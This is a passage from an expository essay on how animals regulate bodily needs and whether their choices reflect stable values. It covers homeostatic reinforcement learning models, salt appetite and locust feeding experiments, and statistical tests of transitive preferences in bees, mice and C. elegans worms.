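Squared deviations make each extra unit of food less rewarding than the last. If the set points for food and water are both 10, an animal that starts with 4 units of food gets rewards of 11, 9 and 7 from the next three. Keramati and Gutkin prefer exponents with n greater than m and m greater than 1, which also make the needs interact. If n is 4 and m is 2, raising food from 4 to 7 gives a reward of 27 when water is at its set point, but only about 14 when water is also at 4. Needs do interact in animals, since hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

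#### Why the rewards need discounting

Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because each drive in between is added once and subtracted once. The total is therefore zero whenever an animal returns to the internal state it started from. An animal whose food reserve falls from 10 to 4 and then recovers to 10 gets a reward of −36 followed by 36. An animal that stays at 10 throughout gets the same total, so the first animal has no reason to avoid starving as long as it recovers in the end.

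If each step's delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is below 1, the starving animal gets −36 + 36γ, or −3.6 when γ is 0.9. The general formula is

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later drives. D₀ is fixed, so the path with the most discounted reward is also the one with the least discounted drive. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, and conclude that animals must discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable.

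This conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If the reward at each step were the negative of the current drive, then even without discounting, the starving animal would score −36 and the steady one 0. The proof therefore explains why an animal that responds to improvements should discount, but not why selection would favour it over one that responds to its current condition.

Maximising a discounted total also explains why animals act before a need arises. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Suppose the alcohol lowers temperature by 2 degrees and the rat can warm itself by 1 degree beforehand. If drive is the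 squared deviation from normal temperature, a rat that warms up has a drive of 1 before the alcohol takes effect and 1 afterwards, instead of 0 and 4. Warming up is better if γ is above 1/3, even though it increases the drive at first.

### Regulation without a common drive

A body can regulate many variables without combining them. The kidneys can save water while the muscles shiver, and neither process has to adjust to the other. Conflicts arise when two needs require different uses of the same limbs. Suppose one control loop makes an animal eat when its food reserve is below 8 units, and another makes it drink when its water reserve is below 8. If the animal has 7 units of food and 4 of water, both loops are active, but only one can control its limbs.

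If the animal acts on the larger shortage, it has a common drive, since comparing the shortages puts them on one scale. But suppose that whichever loop has control keeps it until its reserve reaches 10. Then, of two animals with the same reserves, one that was already eating continues to eat and one that was already drinking continues to drink, so no function of the two reserves alone predicts what both will do. A defender of a single value function can add the animal's current activity to its state. This is reasonable if switching takes time or effort, but the function then has to include more than the distance from the set points.

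Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment that could distinguish their model from a simple control loop. An animal presses a lever for 1-gram portions of food, and the experimenter then cuts the portion to an eighth of a gram. A loop that responds whenever the reserve falls below a threshold would switch at once to a faster, steady rate of pressing. In their model, the animal first waits as long as usual because it still expects a full portion. When it gets too little, it presses in a burst to get back to the set point and then settles at a steady rate. A burst would be evidence that the animal learns to expect a certain reward, but a learned drive for food alone would produce it too. An experimenter would have to vary two needs to show that they share a drive.

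### A repulsive taste that becomes attractive

Salt can be repulsive or attractive depending on how much sodium the body has. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an experiment with 12 rats. A metal lever came out of the wall just before the rats received a dose of salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into their mouths. A second lever signalled sugar solution and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

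The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that mimic a shortage of sodium, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time it appeared. They treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

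The rats can't have relied on a stored value for the lever, because everything they had learned about it was bad. A drive function makes salt rewarding to a depleted rat, but that alone doesn't explain why the rats responded to the lever at once. Learning a separate value for the lever in each internal state wouldn't have helped, because they had never been depleted before. They had to connect the lever with saltiness and re-evaluate saltiness in their new state. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their model that does this by predicting the outcome and then working out how it would change the drive.

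Robinson and Berridge favour a rival account, incentive salience, in which the body's current state changes how attractive a cue is. In their version of the model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), the brain adds log κ to the learned value, where κ depends on the current state. If the learned value is −2, a κ of 1 leaves it unchanged and a κ of 20 raises it to about 1. Multiplying −2 by a positive factor would leave it negative. The rats' interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, so κ must be specific to salt. Keramati and Gutkin's model derives such effects from the distance to each set point, whereas the incentive salience model needs a separate κ for each kind of cue and bodily state.

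Other experiments on salt are hard for both accounts to explain. Robinson and Berridge cite work in which sodium-depleted rats did not perform an action that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt while depleted. In other studies, depleted rats did press a lever that was itself associated with salt. A rat's need may therefore change its response to a cue before changing how it evaluates its own actions. If so, a single value for salt in each bodily state can't explain all of the rat's behaviour towards salt.

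The dopamine response to salt depends on the body's need for sodium. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the taste of salt normally lowered rats' dopamine activity below its resting level, but after sodium depletion it produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dopamine response to a food signal fell quickly when rats were fed until full, without any new pairing of the signal with the food. These results show that the dopamine response doesn't depend only on past rewards, but they are compatible with either one drive or many.

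### Balancing two nutrients

Locusts provide evidence about how an animal combines two needs. The biologists Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer gave them pairs of foods with different proportions of protein and carbohydrate. The locusts ate different amounts of each food depending on the pair, but their total intake of each nutrient was similar across pairs.

Suppose a locust's target is 10 units of protein and 10 of carbohydrate. Food X has 3 units of protein and 1 of carbohydrate per portion, and food Y has 1 and 3. The locust can reach its target with 2.5 portions of each. If the experimenter replaces Y with a food that has 1 unit of protein and 2 of carbohydrate, the locust needs 2 portions of X and 4 of the new food. The amount of X it eats depends on which other food is available, even though its target stays the same.

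Two separate control loops, one for protein and one for carbohydrate, could produce this result. Simpson and his colleagues found that a shortage of protein makes a locust's taste receptors more sensitive to amino acids, and a shortage of carbohydrate makes them more sensitive to sugar. Each shortage therefore makes the food that relieves it more attractive, without the locust having to add the two shortages together.

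An unbalanced diet is a harder test because the two needs conflict. A locust with only food X reaches its protein target after 3⅓ portions but its carbohydrate target only after 10, when it has eaten 30 units of protein. The sum of squared deviations from the two targets is smallest at 4 portions, which provide 12 units of protein and 4 of carbohydrate. If the locust instead minimizes the larger deviation, it eats 5 portions and ends up with 5 units too much protein and 5 too little carbohydrate. Simpson and Raubenheimer have described both patterns in locusts.

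A single scalar drive can fit each feeding pattern, but the drive's shape differs between patterns. When a locust compromises between two nutrients, both affect when it stops eating, but two separate feedback loops pulling in opposite directions could also produce that compromise. To show that one drive governs the locust's feeding, an experimenter would have to estimate the drive's shape from some foods and then use it to predict how much the locust eats of others.

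### Separate values, weighted by need

An animal that wants to respond at once to a new need doesn't have to predict outcomes in detail. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, suggest that it learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights these values by its current needs when it chooses:

V = m_food × V_food + m_water × V_water.

Vamplew and colleagues had argued for separate learning on the same grounds. V_food is the discounted total of food the animal expects from a place or signal, and its weight, m_food, is the animal's current hunger. The model gives the same values as ordinary reinforcement learning if the weights never change. If the weight on salt turns from negative to positive when sodium runs low, the model predicts the rats' sudden approach to the lever.

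The formula is closely related to Keramati and Gutkin's, because the fall in drive from a small meal is roughly the size of the meal times the slope of the drive. With squared deviations, the slope is twice the shortage. At 4 units of food and 8 of water, the weights are therefore 12 and 4, which makes three units of food worth 36 and three of water worth 12. At 10 and 4, they are worth 0 and 36. All four figures are 9 higher than those in the table above, so the order of preference is the same. However, the weighted version doesn't penalise overshooting the set point. Offering slightly hungry animals portions of increasing size could distinguish the two, because the weighted value keeps rising in proportion to the portion, while the fall in drive peaks and then declines.

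Millidge and colleagues' model predicts that some dopamine neurons respond more to one kind of reward than to another. They tested this by reanalysing recordings of 19 neurons from a single monkey that saw signals for different amounts of juice or banana. The neurons responded to the overall value of the expected reward, but some responded more strongly to signals for banana and others to signals for juice. They call the test preliminary. Juice and banana also differ in taste and texture, so the neurons may not be tracking hunger and thirst. Recording the same neurons while the monkey went from hungry to thirsty would test this more directly.

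Even if such neurons are common, they would support separate learning but not separate choice, because the model adds the weighted values before the animal acts.

#### One learner or four

Learning about each need separately may also be faster. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two simulated agents on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Each agent had four internal levels, which started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 at every step and had set points of 5. The single-reward agent had one neural network and was rewarded for reducing a drive that combined all four needs. The modular agent had four smaller networks, one for each need. It added up their values for each move and usually took the move with the highest sum. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters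 in total.

The single-reward agent did better the longer it spent moving partly at random at the start of its 30,000 steps, up to 10,000 steps, the longest period tested. The modular agent did at least as well with almost no such period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also provides exploration for the others. For example, when thirst leads the agent to water, its hunger module also learns what is there.

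Halfway through another test, the experimenters fixed the fourth level at 20, far above its set point. The single-reward agent lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. But the two agents also had different drive functions. The single-reward agent's drive was the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers, so the constant deviation of 15 made changes in the other deviations count for very little. Reducing one of them from 3 to 2 gave the single-reward agent a reward of only about 0.14, which left it little to learn from. The same change gave the modular agent a reward of 5, because each of its modules ignored the other deviations. A fairer comparison would have used the sum of the four separate drives for the single-reward agent.

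The results on exploration give a reason why brains might learn about needs separately, though a simulated grid is weak evidence about animals.

### Where rewards and set points come from

A video game's program awards points, but a squirrel's environment doesn't assign a value to an acorn. An animal senses a taste or a feeling of warmth and has to work out its value. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox and propose that reward is a by-product of measuring progress towards a desired state.

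The brain must estimate this progress, since food takes time to digest. In an experiment that David McFarland reported in 1969, thirsty animals could peck a key for water, which went into the mouth in one group and through a tube into the stomach in the other. Only the first group learned to use the key, although water quenched thirst equally by either route. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the reward depends on the effect the brain estimates from the water's taste, while the actual effect determines when the animal has had enough.

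Keramati and Gutkin's account answers an old objection to Hull, that animals like saccharin although it meets no need. In their account, animals overestimate saccharin's effect on their needs because it tastes sweet. Animals often have to learn such effects from experience. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (2022) points out that many animals get most of their water from food, so they probably have to learn from the after-effects which foods relieve thirst. But explaining a useless craving as a mistaken estimate is informative only if the account also predicts when experience will correct the mistake.

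Staying near a set point isn't always the best way to survive. Suppose a small bird has 4 units of energy at dusk and needs 10 to live through the night. One patch offers 3 units for certain, and another offers 6 or nothing with equal chances. A bird that minimises its expected squared deviation from 10 takes the certain 3 units, because the expected squared deviation is 9 for that patch and 18 for the gamble. It then dies, whereas the gamble would have given it a 50% chance of survival. Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence that birds do take risks at dusk, and they treat the energy a bird needs for the night as a set point. A set point explains this risk-taking only if the drive falls sharply at the threshold. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the drive has a different shape, which makes animals cautious.

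Many human goals have no obvious physiological set point. Juechems and Summerfield extend the model to goals such as becoming a lawyer, with the desired state as the set point. They cite an experiment in which people collected lions and elephants for an imaginary zoo and were paid according to whichever animal they had fewer of. People took account of both the size of each offer and which animal they were short of. But the experimenters had made balance profitable, so the experiment shows that people can pursue a balance, not that they already have such set points. Juechems and Summerfield also admit that their account threatens to be circular. If people choose goals for their rewards, and rewards measure progress towards goals, something else has to explain the first goal. They think it is safe to assume that the set points for hunger and thirst are innate.

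#### When set points move

Even physiological set points can move. A fever raises the temperature that the body defends, and the theory of allostasis holds that the body adjusts its set points ahead of expected demands. Experience may also move them. *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* (Greenwood et al., 2014) found that one day of drinking strong salt solution reduced rats' later appetite for salt, but a day of dehydration or of salty food did not. The rats may have acquired a new set point for sodium or learned something about salty drinks.

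An animal's choices alone often can't show whether its set point has changed or something else has. Suppose an animal at its set point of 10 still eats three units of a delicious food. Keramati and Gutkin represent this by adding a bonus for taste to the fall in drive. If drive is the squared deviation from the set point, the meal raises it from 0 to 9, so a bonus of 12 makes the reward −9 + 12 = 3. A set point of 12 with no bonus also gives a reward of 3, because drive falls from 4 to 1. The two versions give the same reward for this food at every level of hunger. A third version also gives the same rewards, with the set point still at 10 but the animal perceiving its reserve as 2 units lower than it is.

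Other physiologists think that some variables, including body weight, have no set point. A lake can stay at a steady level because inflow balances outflow, even though nothing aims for that level. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can write a function whose minimum is the level at which such a system settles. This is true, but it gives no reason to think that the animal measures its distance from that level or finds it rewarding to get closer.

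A theorist has to measure the set point independently of the choices it is meant to explain, as with hunger or mood. If a feverish rat shivers at a normal body temperature, the experimenter can estimate its new set point from the shivering and use that to predict when the rat will press a lever for heat.

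## Whether animals really have intransitive preferences

Preference cycles count against a stable value function only if animals have them. Showing that they do is hard, because an experimenter has to infer an animal's preference from a limited number of visits, and the animal takes one option on some visits and the other on the rest.

### Noise, averages and small samples

Suppose a bird has stable values but chooses with some noise. It takes worms over seeds 60% of the time, seeds over berries 60% of the time, and worms over berries 70% of the time. An experimenter who tests each pair once will see a cycle 22% of the time. A bird with no preferences that picks at random will produce one 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles.

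She therefore has to test each pair many times and record how often the animal chooses each option. Psychologists distinguish three strengths of transitivity for such data. Suppose an animal takes A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time.

| Condition | How often the animal must take A over C | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half the time | 50% or more |
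| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the smaller of the other two proportions | 60% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the larger of the other two proportions | 70% or more |

Fixed values imply the strong condition if every choice is equally noisy. The gap in value between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, and a larger gap leads to fewer mistakes.

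But some pairs are easier to compare than others. A bird might take a long worm over a slightly shorter one 95% of the time, because the difference is easy to see. It might be much worse at comparing worms with berries, taking the short worm over the berry 60% of the time and the long worm over the berry 62% of the time. These choices break the strong condition, although the bird's values stay in the same order throughout. The proportions form a cycle only if the weak condition fails.

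Averaging over animals that disagree can produce a loop of preferences that no single animal has, which is known as the Condorcet paradox (or voting paradox). Suppose a third of a flock ranks worms over seeds over berries, another third ranks seeds over berries over worms, and the rest rank berries over worms over seeds. Two-thirds of the flock then prefer worms to seeds, two-thirds prefer seeds to berries, and two-thirds prefer berries to worms. A single bird that switched between the three rankings from day to day, using each equally often, would produce the same proportions, though its values wouldn't be stable.

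Such a mixture can only produce a cycle up to a certain strength. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three proportions can't add up to more than 2, however the rankings are mixed. The flock is at the limit, since three times two-thirds is 2. A loop with 60% on each pair breaks weak stochastic transitivity, but it adds up to only 1.8, so it could still come from transitive rankings. A loop with 75% on each pair couldn't, because it adds up to 2.25.

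Small samples also lead to the opposite error, making animals look more consistent than they are. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* scored a female fish as preferring whichever of two males she spent more time beside, and compared the proportion of transitive females with the 75% expected from random choice. If only five females were tested and all chose at random, there would be a 24% chance that all five looked transitive. A result above 75% also doesn't show that every female is transitive, since a group in which one female in ten had a genuine cycle would still score 90%.

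The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and four colleagues wrote a guide to these problems for animal scientists. According to a summary of it, *Key concepts, mathematical models, and statistical techniques for testing animal behavior rationality* (2021), the guide describes five hurdles:

- working out what transitive preferences imply about observable choices, especially when the data pool many individuals
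- describing mathematically what a population with different transitive rankings can do
- avoiding straw men, as when researchers reject the same null hypothesis in support of theories that contradict each other
- using statistics suited to hypotheses about order
- deciding how much weight to give to the simplicity of a theory

The guide reviews prominent studies of animal choice and concludes that claims that animals are rational or irrational have typically lacked sufficient support. Evidence against random choice, for example, shows that an animal has some preferences but not that they are transitive, because an animal with cyclic preferences wouldn't choose at random either.

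### Bees, jays and gamblers

The best-known reports of intransitive preferences in animals come from experiments where the options trade one feature against another. In 1994 Sharoni Shafir offered honeybees artificial flowers that differed in how much nectar they held and how deep a bee had to reach for it, and reported that some bees' choices were intransitive. In 2001 Thomas Waite reported a similar result in gray jays. The birds chose between portions of one, two or three raisins, with larger portions placed further inside a tube. They preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but they didn't prefer one to three.

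A jay that compares the portions one feature at a time could easily behave like this. If one extra raisin isn't worth the extra distance but two are, its preferences form a cycle, like those of the man who chooses ice cream by taste until the difference in reflux becomes too large. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* notes that, with one exception, researchers had found violations of transitivity and related principles only when options varied in more than one dimension. This is what we would expect if feature-by-feature comparison causes the violations, because an animal that compares options on only one feature and always takes the larger amount can't produce a cycle.

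The most famous human example, Tversky's 1969 experiment, has the same structure. People chose between pairs drawn from five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each one after that raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The expected winnings rose from about $1.46 for the first gamble to $1.83 for the last. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Some people chose the larger prize when they compared neighbours, but the better chance when they compared the first gamble with the last.

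Tversky offered each pair 20 times, which reduces the problem of noise. However, he picked eight people out of 18 because a preliminary session suggested that they might choose intransitively. His results could show that such people exist, but not how common they are.

In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They argue that a claim that an individual has intransitive preferences needs evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt", and conclude that unambiguous evidence is lacking. Their main objection is that a person whose ranking varies from trial to trial can produce the same choice proportions as a person with cyclic preferences.

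The objection is stronger for long loops. Suppose someone switches at random between five rankings of Tversky's gambles, each of which starts at a different gamble and then follows the loop. She will agree with each link of the loop 80% of the time, although all five rankings are transitive. An experimenter might well take these figures as conclusive evidence that her preferences are cyclic.

But a mixture of transitive rankings can fit many patterns of choice. If the proportions for three pairs could each fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, two-thirds of the possible combinations would fit some such mixture, so a fit is weak evidence that an animal's preferences are transitive. The conclusion that nobody has proved intransitivity is therefore much better supported than the conclusion that people are transitive.

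Other researchers think the cycles are real. Sulis and Khan describe experiments by Butler and Pogrebna that used a paradox about chance discovered by Steinhaus and Trybula. Suppose three gambles each have three equally likely prizes:

| Gamble | Possible prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 | 5 |

Gamble A pays more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, each in five of the nine possible combinations of outcomes. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna concluded that their participants' cycles came from intransitive preferences and not from noise. Their design has the advantage that this rule predicts the direction of the cycle in advance. Noise should produce cycles in both directions, and unstable rankings would favour the predicted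 direction only for some further reason.

### Animals that choose consistently

The mouse study mentioned above is among the most careful tests that found transitive preferences. Fifteen female mice lived in cages with four water dispensers, which identified each mouse by a chip under its skin. In one experiment the dispensers gave drops of different sizes, from 6 to 22 microlitres. In the other they gave drops of one size with different probabilities, from 20% to 80%. The mice averaged 585 visits a night, and the experimenters discarded the first 250 to give each mouse time to learn which dispensers were better. The next night they swapped the two better dispensers and repeated the test, in case some mice simply preferred one corner.

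The mice's choices were consistent with all three conditions of stochastic transitivity. The evidence is clear for the weak condition, since every relevant preference was significantly above 50%. For the strong condition, seven of the eight comparisons went in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically significant, and the eighth went slightly the other way. The mice therefore showed no detectable violation of the strong condition, but the results don't establish that they satisfy it. Adding a poorer dispenser didn't change the mice's relative preference between the two better ones.

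But the options differed only in volume or only in probability, so a mouse that compared two dispensers directly, without assigning a value to either, would also have chosen transitively. The result shows that mice can choose consistently when one option is larger or more likely and otherwise the same, but not how they would choose between a large, unlikely drop and a small, certain one.

As Katzen and colleagues describe Arbuthnott's experiment, male fruit flies chose between females from ten inbred strains, and their choices ranked the strains in a single order. Random preferences would almost never produce such a ranking. Females from different strains probably differ in many ways, so this is better evidence for a common scale than the mice provide. It is less clear whether any one fly has consistent preferences, since a group's average can be consistent even if some of its members' preferences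 aren't.

Monkeys also seem to choose transitively in laboratory tasks. *Smarter than humans*, a review of monkey experiments by Schultz, Stauffer and colleagues, describes the monkeys' economic preferences as complete and transitive.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell without a nervous system, shows why transitivity isn't enough to establish fixed values. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman reported in 2011 that its choices between pairs of foods were transitive when the foods varied in quality and in exposure to light, which it avoids. But adding a third, poorer option increased its preference for one of the original options, so its preferences depended on which other foods were available. Some papers therefore cite the study as evidence of rationality and others as evidence of irrationality, and both can be right.

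#### When the options are nearly equal

A more recent study suggests that how often preferences are intransitive depends largely on how different the options are. In *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) offered people, macaques and mice every pair from a set of options and counted the intransitive triplets.

| Choosers | Options | Intransitive triplets |
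|---|---|---|
| 25 people | 7 pictures with very different emotional tones | 2.8% |
| 16 people | The same 7 pictures, two years later | 0% |
| 48 people | 7 pictures with more similar tones | 4.4% |
| 6 macaques | 5 drinks, from fruit juice to bitter quinine | 0% |
| 11 mice | 5 drinks, from almond milk to quinine | 0% |
| 11 mice | Water and 4 weak solutions of sugar, salt or acid | 31.8% |

Mice choosing completely at random would produce about 25%, so the last figure is less striking than it looks. The mice also disagreed with one another about almost everything, and as a group they ranked a weaker sugar solution above a stronger one. Most likely they had little preference among these drinks, so noise determined the order.

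The researchers then counted a preference only if a mouse chose one drink at least 65% of the time, and treated anything closer as a tie. This raised the figure for the weak solutions to 54.5%. Five drinks make ten triplets, and at most five can be cycles at once, so a figure above 50% must include triplets with ties. A stricter standard for preference can therefore make animals look less transitive, depending on how the analysis treats ties.

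*Rating enrichment items by female group-housed laboratory mice* found a 13.3% rate of intransitivity when 12 mice chose between objects that made them work for food. This is lower than would be expected from random choice but well above the rate for choices between clearly different drinks.

This pattern fits the earlier argument that cycles should survive natural selection only among options of similar value. But it also fits stable values with noisy choices, because noise is most likely to reverse a choice when the values are close. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing the same individuals many more times on the same pairs of similarly valued options. Each person in these experiments saw each pair only once, so a few careless answers could have produced the small number of cycles in the human data.

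### An odour cycle in worms

The strongest evidence for a genuine preference cycle in a nonhuman animal comes from a 2019 study of the nematode worm *C. elegans* by Shachar Iwanir and colleagues, *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*. The worms were genetically identical, had grown up in the same conditions and had gone without food for a similar time before each test, so they differed from one another much less than wild birds in a flock would.

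The experimenters put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with one chemical at two opposite edges and a second chemical at the other two. A paralysing agent held each worm at whichever chemical it reached. After an hour, the experimenters counted the worms on each side. They used a total of 27 doses of seven attractive chemicals, plus a blank, and tested all 378 pairs over 58 days.

In over 85% of the pairs, the worms preferred the option that had attracted them more strongly when tested against a blank. A researcher could therefore predict most of the worms' choices from one number for each option.

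The 28 options also make 3,276 triplets, but the experimenters had tested many pairs only a few times. They used the variation between days to estimate how reliable each result was, and could classify only 351 triplets with 95% confidence. Of these, 243 contained three different chemicals, and about 3% of those, or roughly seven, were full cycles.

That percentage is weak evidence on its own. If each classification has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, there could be as many as 12 mistakes among the 243 triplets, which is more than the number of cycles. It also doesn't estimate how often worms would have cycles in nature. Iwanir and colleagues put intransitive cases in total at about 10–15%, but note that this figure depends heavily on which chemicals are tested and how reliable the data are.

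They therefore used the survey to look for a cycle they could test properly. Many of the suspicious triplets contained diacetyl, isoamyl alcohol and trimethylthiazole, three odours that attract worms. After adjusting the doses, the experimenters found a combination in which worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. They repeated the measurements on 14 days, and all three preferences were highly significant. The cycle is real, though unrepresentative because the experimenters chose the doses to produce it.

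#### Ruling out the voting paradox

The experimenters tested the worms in groups, so the cycle might have come from combining worms with different transitive rankings. To check, they retested the few worms that had gone to trimethylthiazole. Worms from a minority with a different ranking should have gone to it again, but most went to diacetyl, so their first choice was probably noise.

Testing one pair in this way is enough to rule out stable differences between worms as the explanation for the cycle. Suppose every worm prefers diacetyl to trimethylthiazole and has a transitive ranking. A worm that prefers trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol must then prefer diacetyl to isoamyl alcohol. The cycle requires one majority to prefer trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and another to prefer isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl. Any two majorities share at least one worm, and no worm with a transitive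 ranking could have both preferences.

The retest doesn't rule out the possibility that worms' rankings change from one moment to the next. A worm that ranked trimethylthiazole first in one test might rank diacetyl first in the next. The study also sums the strengths of preference around the loop, but a mixture of rankings can also make that sum nonzero.

A third experiment is more useful here, although Iwanir and colleagues ran it for a different purpose. They offered worms isoamyl alcohol and diacetyl at similar doses, and about twice as many went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When they added trimethylthiazole, this ratio roughly reversed, and diacetyl's share rose to over half. Only about 10% of the worms went to the new odour.

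This breaks regularity, the rule that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. No mixture of rankings can break that rule, because a new option can displace diacetyl from the top of a worm's ranking but can't move it there. This holds no matter how often the rankings change, as long as the menu doesn't change them. Together with the retest, the violation makes it very likely that the odours alter one another's appeal and that the cycle isn't a product of averaging.

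#### From the cycle to a receptor

The experimenters also traced the interaction between diacetyl and trimethylthiazole to particular neurons. When they spread a moderate amount of diacetyl through the dish, the worms avoided trimethylthiazole, which had previously attracted them. Spreading trimethylthiazole didn't change their attraction to diacetyl.

A pair of sensory neurons called AWA responds to both odours. Recordings of calcium, which rises when these neurons are active, showed that each odour weakened AWA's response to the other. Because this effect is mutual, it can't by itself explain why behaviour changes in only one direction. A clue comes from worms with defective AWA neurons, which avoided trimethylthiazole even without diacetyl but were still attracted to diacetyl, though less strongly.

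The likely explanation is that trimethylthiazole both attracts the worm, through AWA, and weakly repels it, through other neurons. Normally the attraction is stronger, but diacetyl weakens AWA's response to trimethylthiazole, so the repulsion becomes the stronger effect. Diacetyl causes no comparable repulsion, so weakening AWA's response to it doesn't turn the worm away.

The most direct test used worms without the receptor through which AWA detects diacetyl. These worms were attracted to trimethylthiazole as usual, but adding diacetyl no longer turned them away. This is much better evidence than a model that merely fits the choices, because the experimenters removed the supposed cause of the interaction and the interaction disappeared. They did not report whether worms without the receptor rank all three odours transitively, which would still be worth checking.

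The location of the interaction also helps explain why violations of transitivity of all strengths were more common in triplets of odours alone than in triplets that mixed odours with salts. Two odours are more likely than an odour and a salt to share sensory neurons, where they can interfere with one another.

The worms were choosing between smells, not foods, and the doses may not have been ones they would meet in the wild. A worm that followed its preferences around the cycle wouldn't necessarily lose any food. The experiment shows that worms can have cyclic preferences, in the sense that they reliably go to one odour over another, but it doesn't show that these preferences make them choose badly between real foods.

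### Food choices that look consistent

The other worm study used real food and reached the opposite conclusion. Katzen and colleagues tested whether worms' choices between two kinds of bacteria satisfy GARP, the consistency test for purchases under a budget. One kind counts as the better food because worms grow faster on it.

Because worms don't use money, the experimenters measured the price of food in pumps of the throat. Worms swallow bacteria by pumping, and each pump takes in roughly the same volume of liquid. If the liquid has half as many bacteria in it, the worm needs twice as many pumps to eat the same amount, so the experimenters diluted a food to raise its price.

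Each worm was held by the middle at the border between two streams, each carrying a different food, so that it could swing its head from one to the other. Electrodes recorded every pump of its throat for 12 minutes. The worm could not feed from both streams with the same pump, so its pumps acted as a budget to divide between the two foods. The experiment used seven combinations of food densities. Some worms had spent a day with both foods beforehand, and others had not.

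The worms used a larger share of their pumps on the better food as it became relatively denser, and most of their pumps on the poorer food when the better one was dilute enough. The experimenters found no violation of GARP in the average amounts that either group ate on the seven menus.

#### How hard the test was

A pass is informative only if an inconsistent animal would have failed. Katzen and colleagues simulated worms that divided their pumps at random, with every division equally likely. These worms passed the seven-menu test 87% of the time. The menus made it hard to be inconsistent, partly because two of them were close to one edge of the range of possible choices.

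The experimenters also estimated, from 100 million simulations, that sampling error was very unlikely to have hidden a violation in the real data. The averages were therefore precise enough for the seven menus used, but the test was still easy to pass, since the 87% figure means those menus would have caught few random choosers.

They then predicted how worms would choose from a set of 11 menus that economists often use with people, without offering those menus to any worms. Random choosers satisfy GARP on this set only 6% of the time. The predictions, which came from a smooth curve fitted to the worms' choices on the original menus, satisfied it. When they added random variation to the predictions, at least 98% of the simulated data sets passed.

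The shape of the curve guarantees this result. As Katzen and colleagues prove, choices between two goods satisfy GARP whenever the share of the budget spent on a good never falls as that good becomes relatively cheaper. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose two budget lines cross, and the better food is relatively cheaper on the second line. The most of it that the worm could eat is then larger on the second line than on the first.
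2. If the worm also spends at least as large a share of its pumps on that food, it must eat more of it on the second line.
3. A violation would require the worm to eat more of it on the first line, beyond the point where the lines cross, and less of it on the second, before that point. So there can't be one.

The fruit buyer who failed the test earlier did the reverse, spending three-quarters of the budget on oranges when they cost 2 but only a quarter when they cost 1.

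The rising curve is a real finding about worms, but once we know that the curve rises, the 11-menu result adds no further information. The proof also covers a flat curve. A worm that ignored the food and swung its head from side to side at a steady rate would make half its pumps in each stream, whatever the densities. It would satisfy GARP on any set of menus, as if it were maximising the product of the two amounts. So an animal can pass the test without valuing anything, although the real worms did respond to the food.

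#### One menu per worm

GARP compares a chooser's decisions across menus, but each worm saw only one menu, because a longer test would have changed how hungry it was. Each point tested is an average over 6 to 28 worms.

Averaging makes the result hard to interpret for two reasons. The averages rose smoothly with price, but individual worms might still have been inconsistent if they had seen all seven menus. Also, a group of worms that chose at random would have an average share close to one half on every menu, much like the worm that ignores its food, so it would probably pass the 11-menu test much more often than the 6% calculated for a single random chooser. The warning about pooled data in Regenwetter's guide applies to evidence for consistency as much as to evidence for cycles.

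The experiment still gives some support to a value function as a description of the average worm, because the average response to price was orderly and might not have been. But the absence of violations isn't strong evidence that an individual worm has stable values, and it can't refute the evidence for the odour cycle.

### Two results in one species

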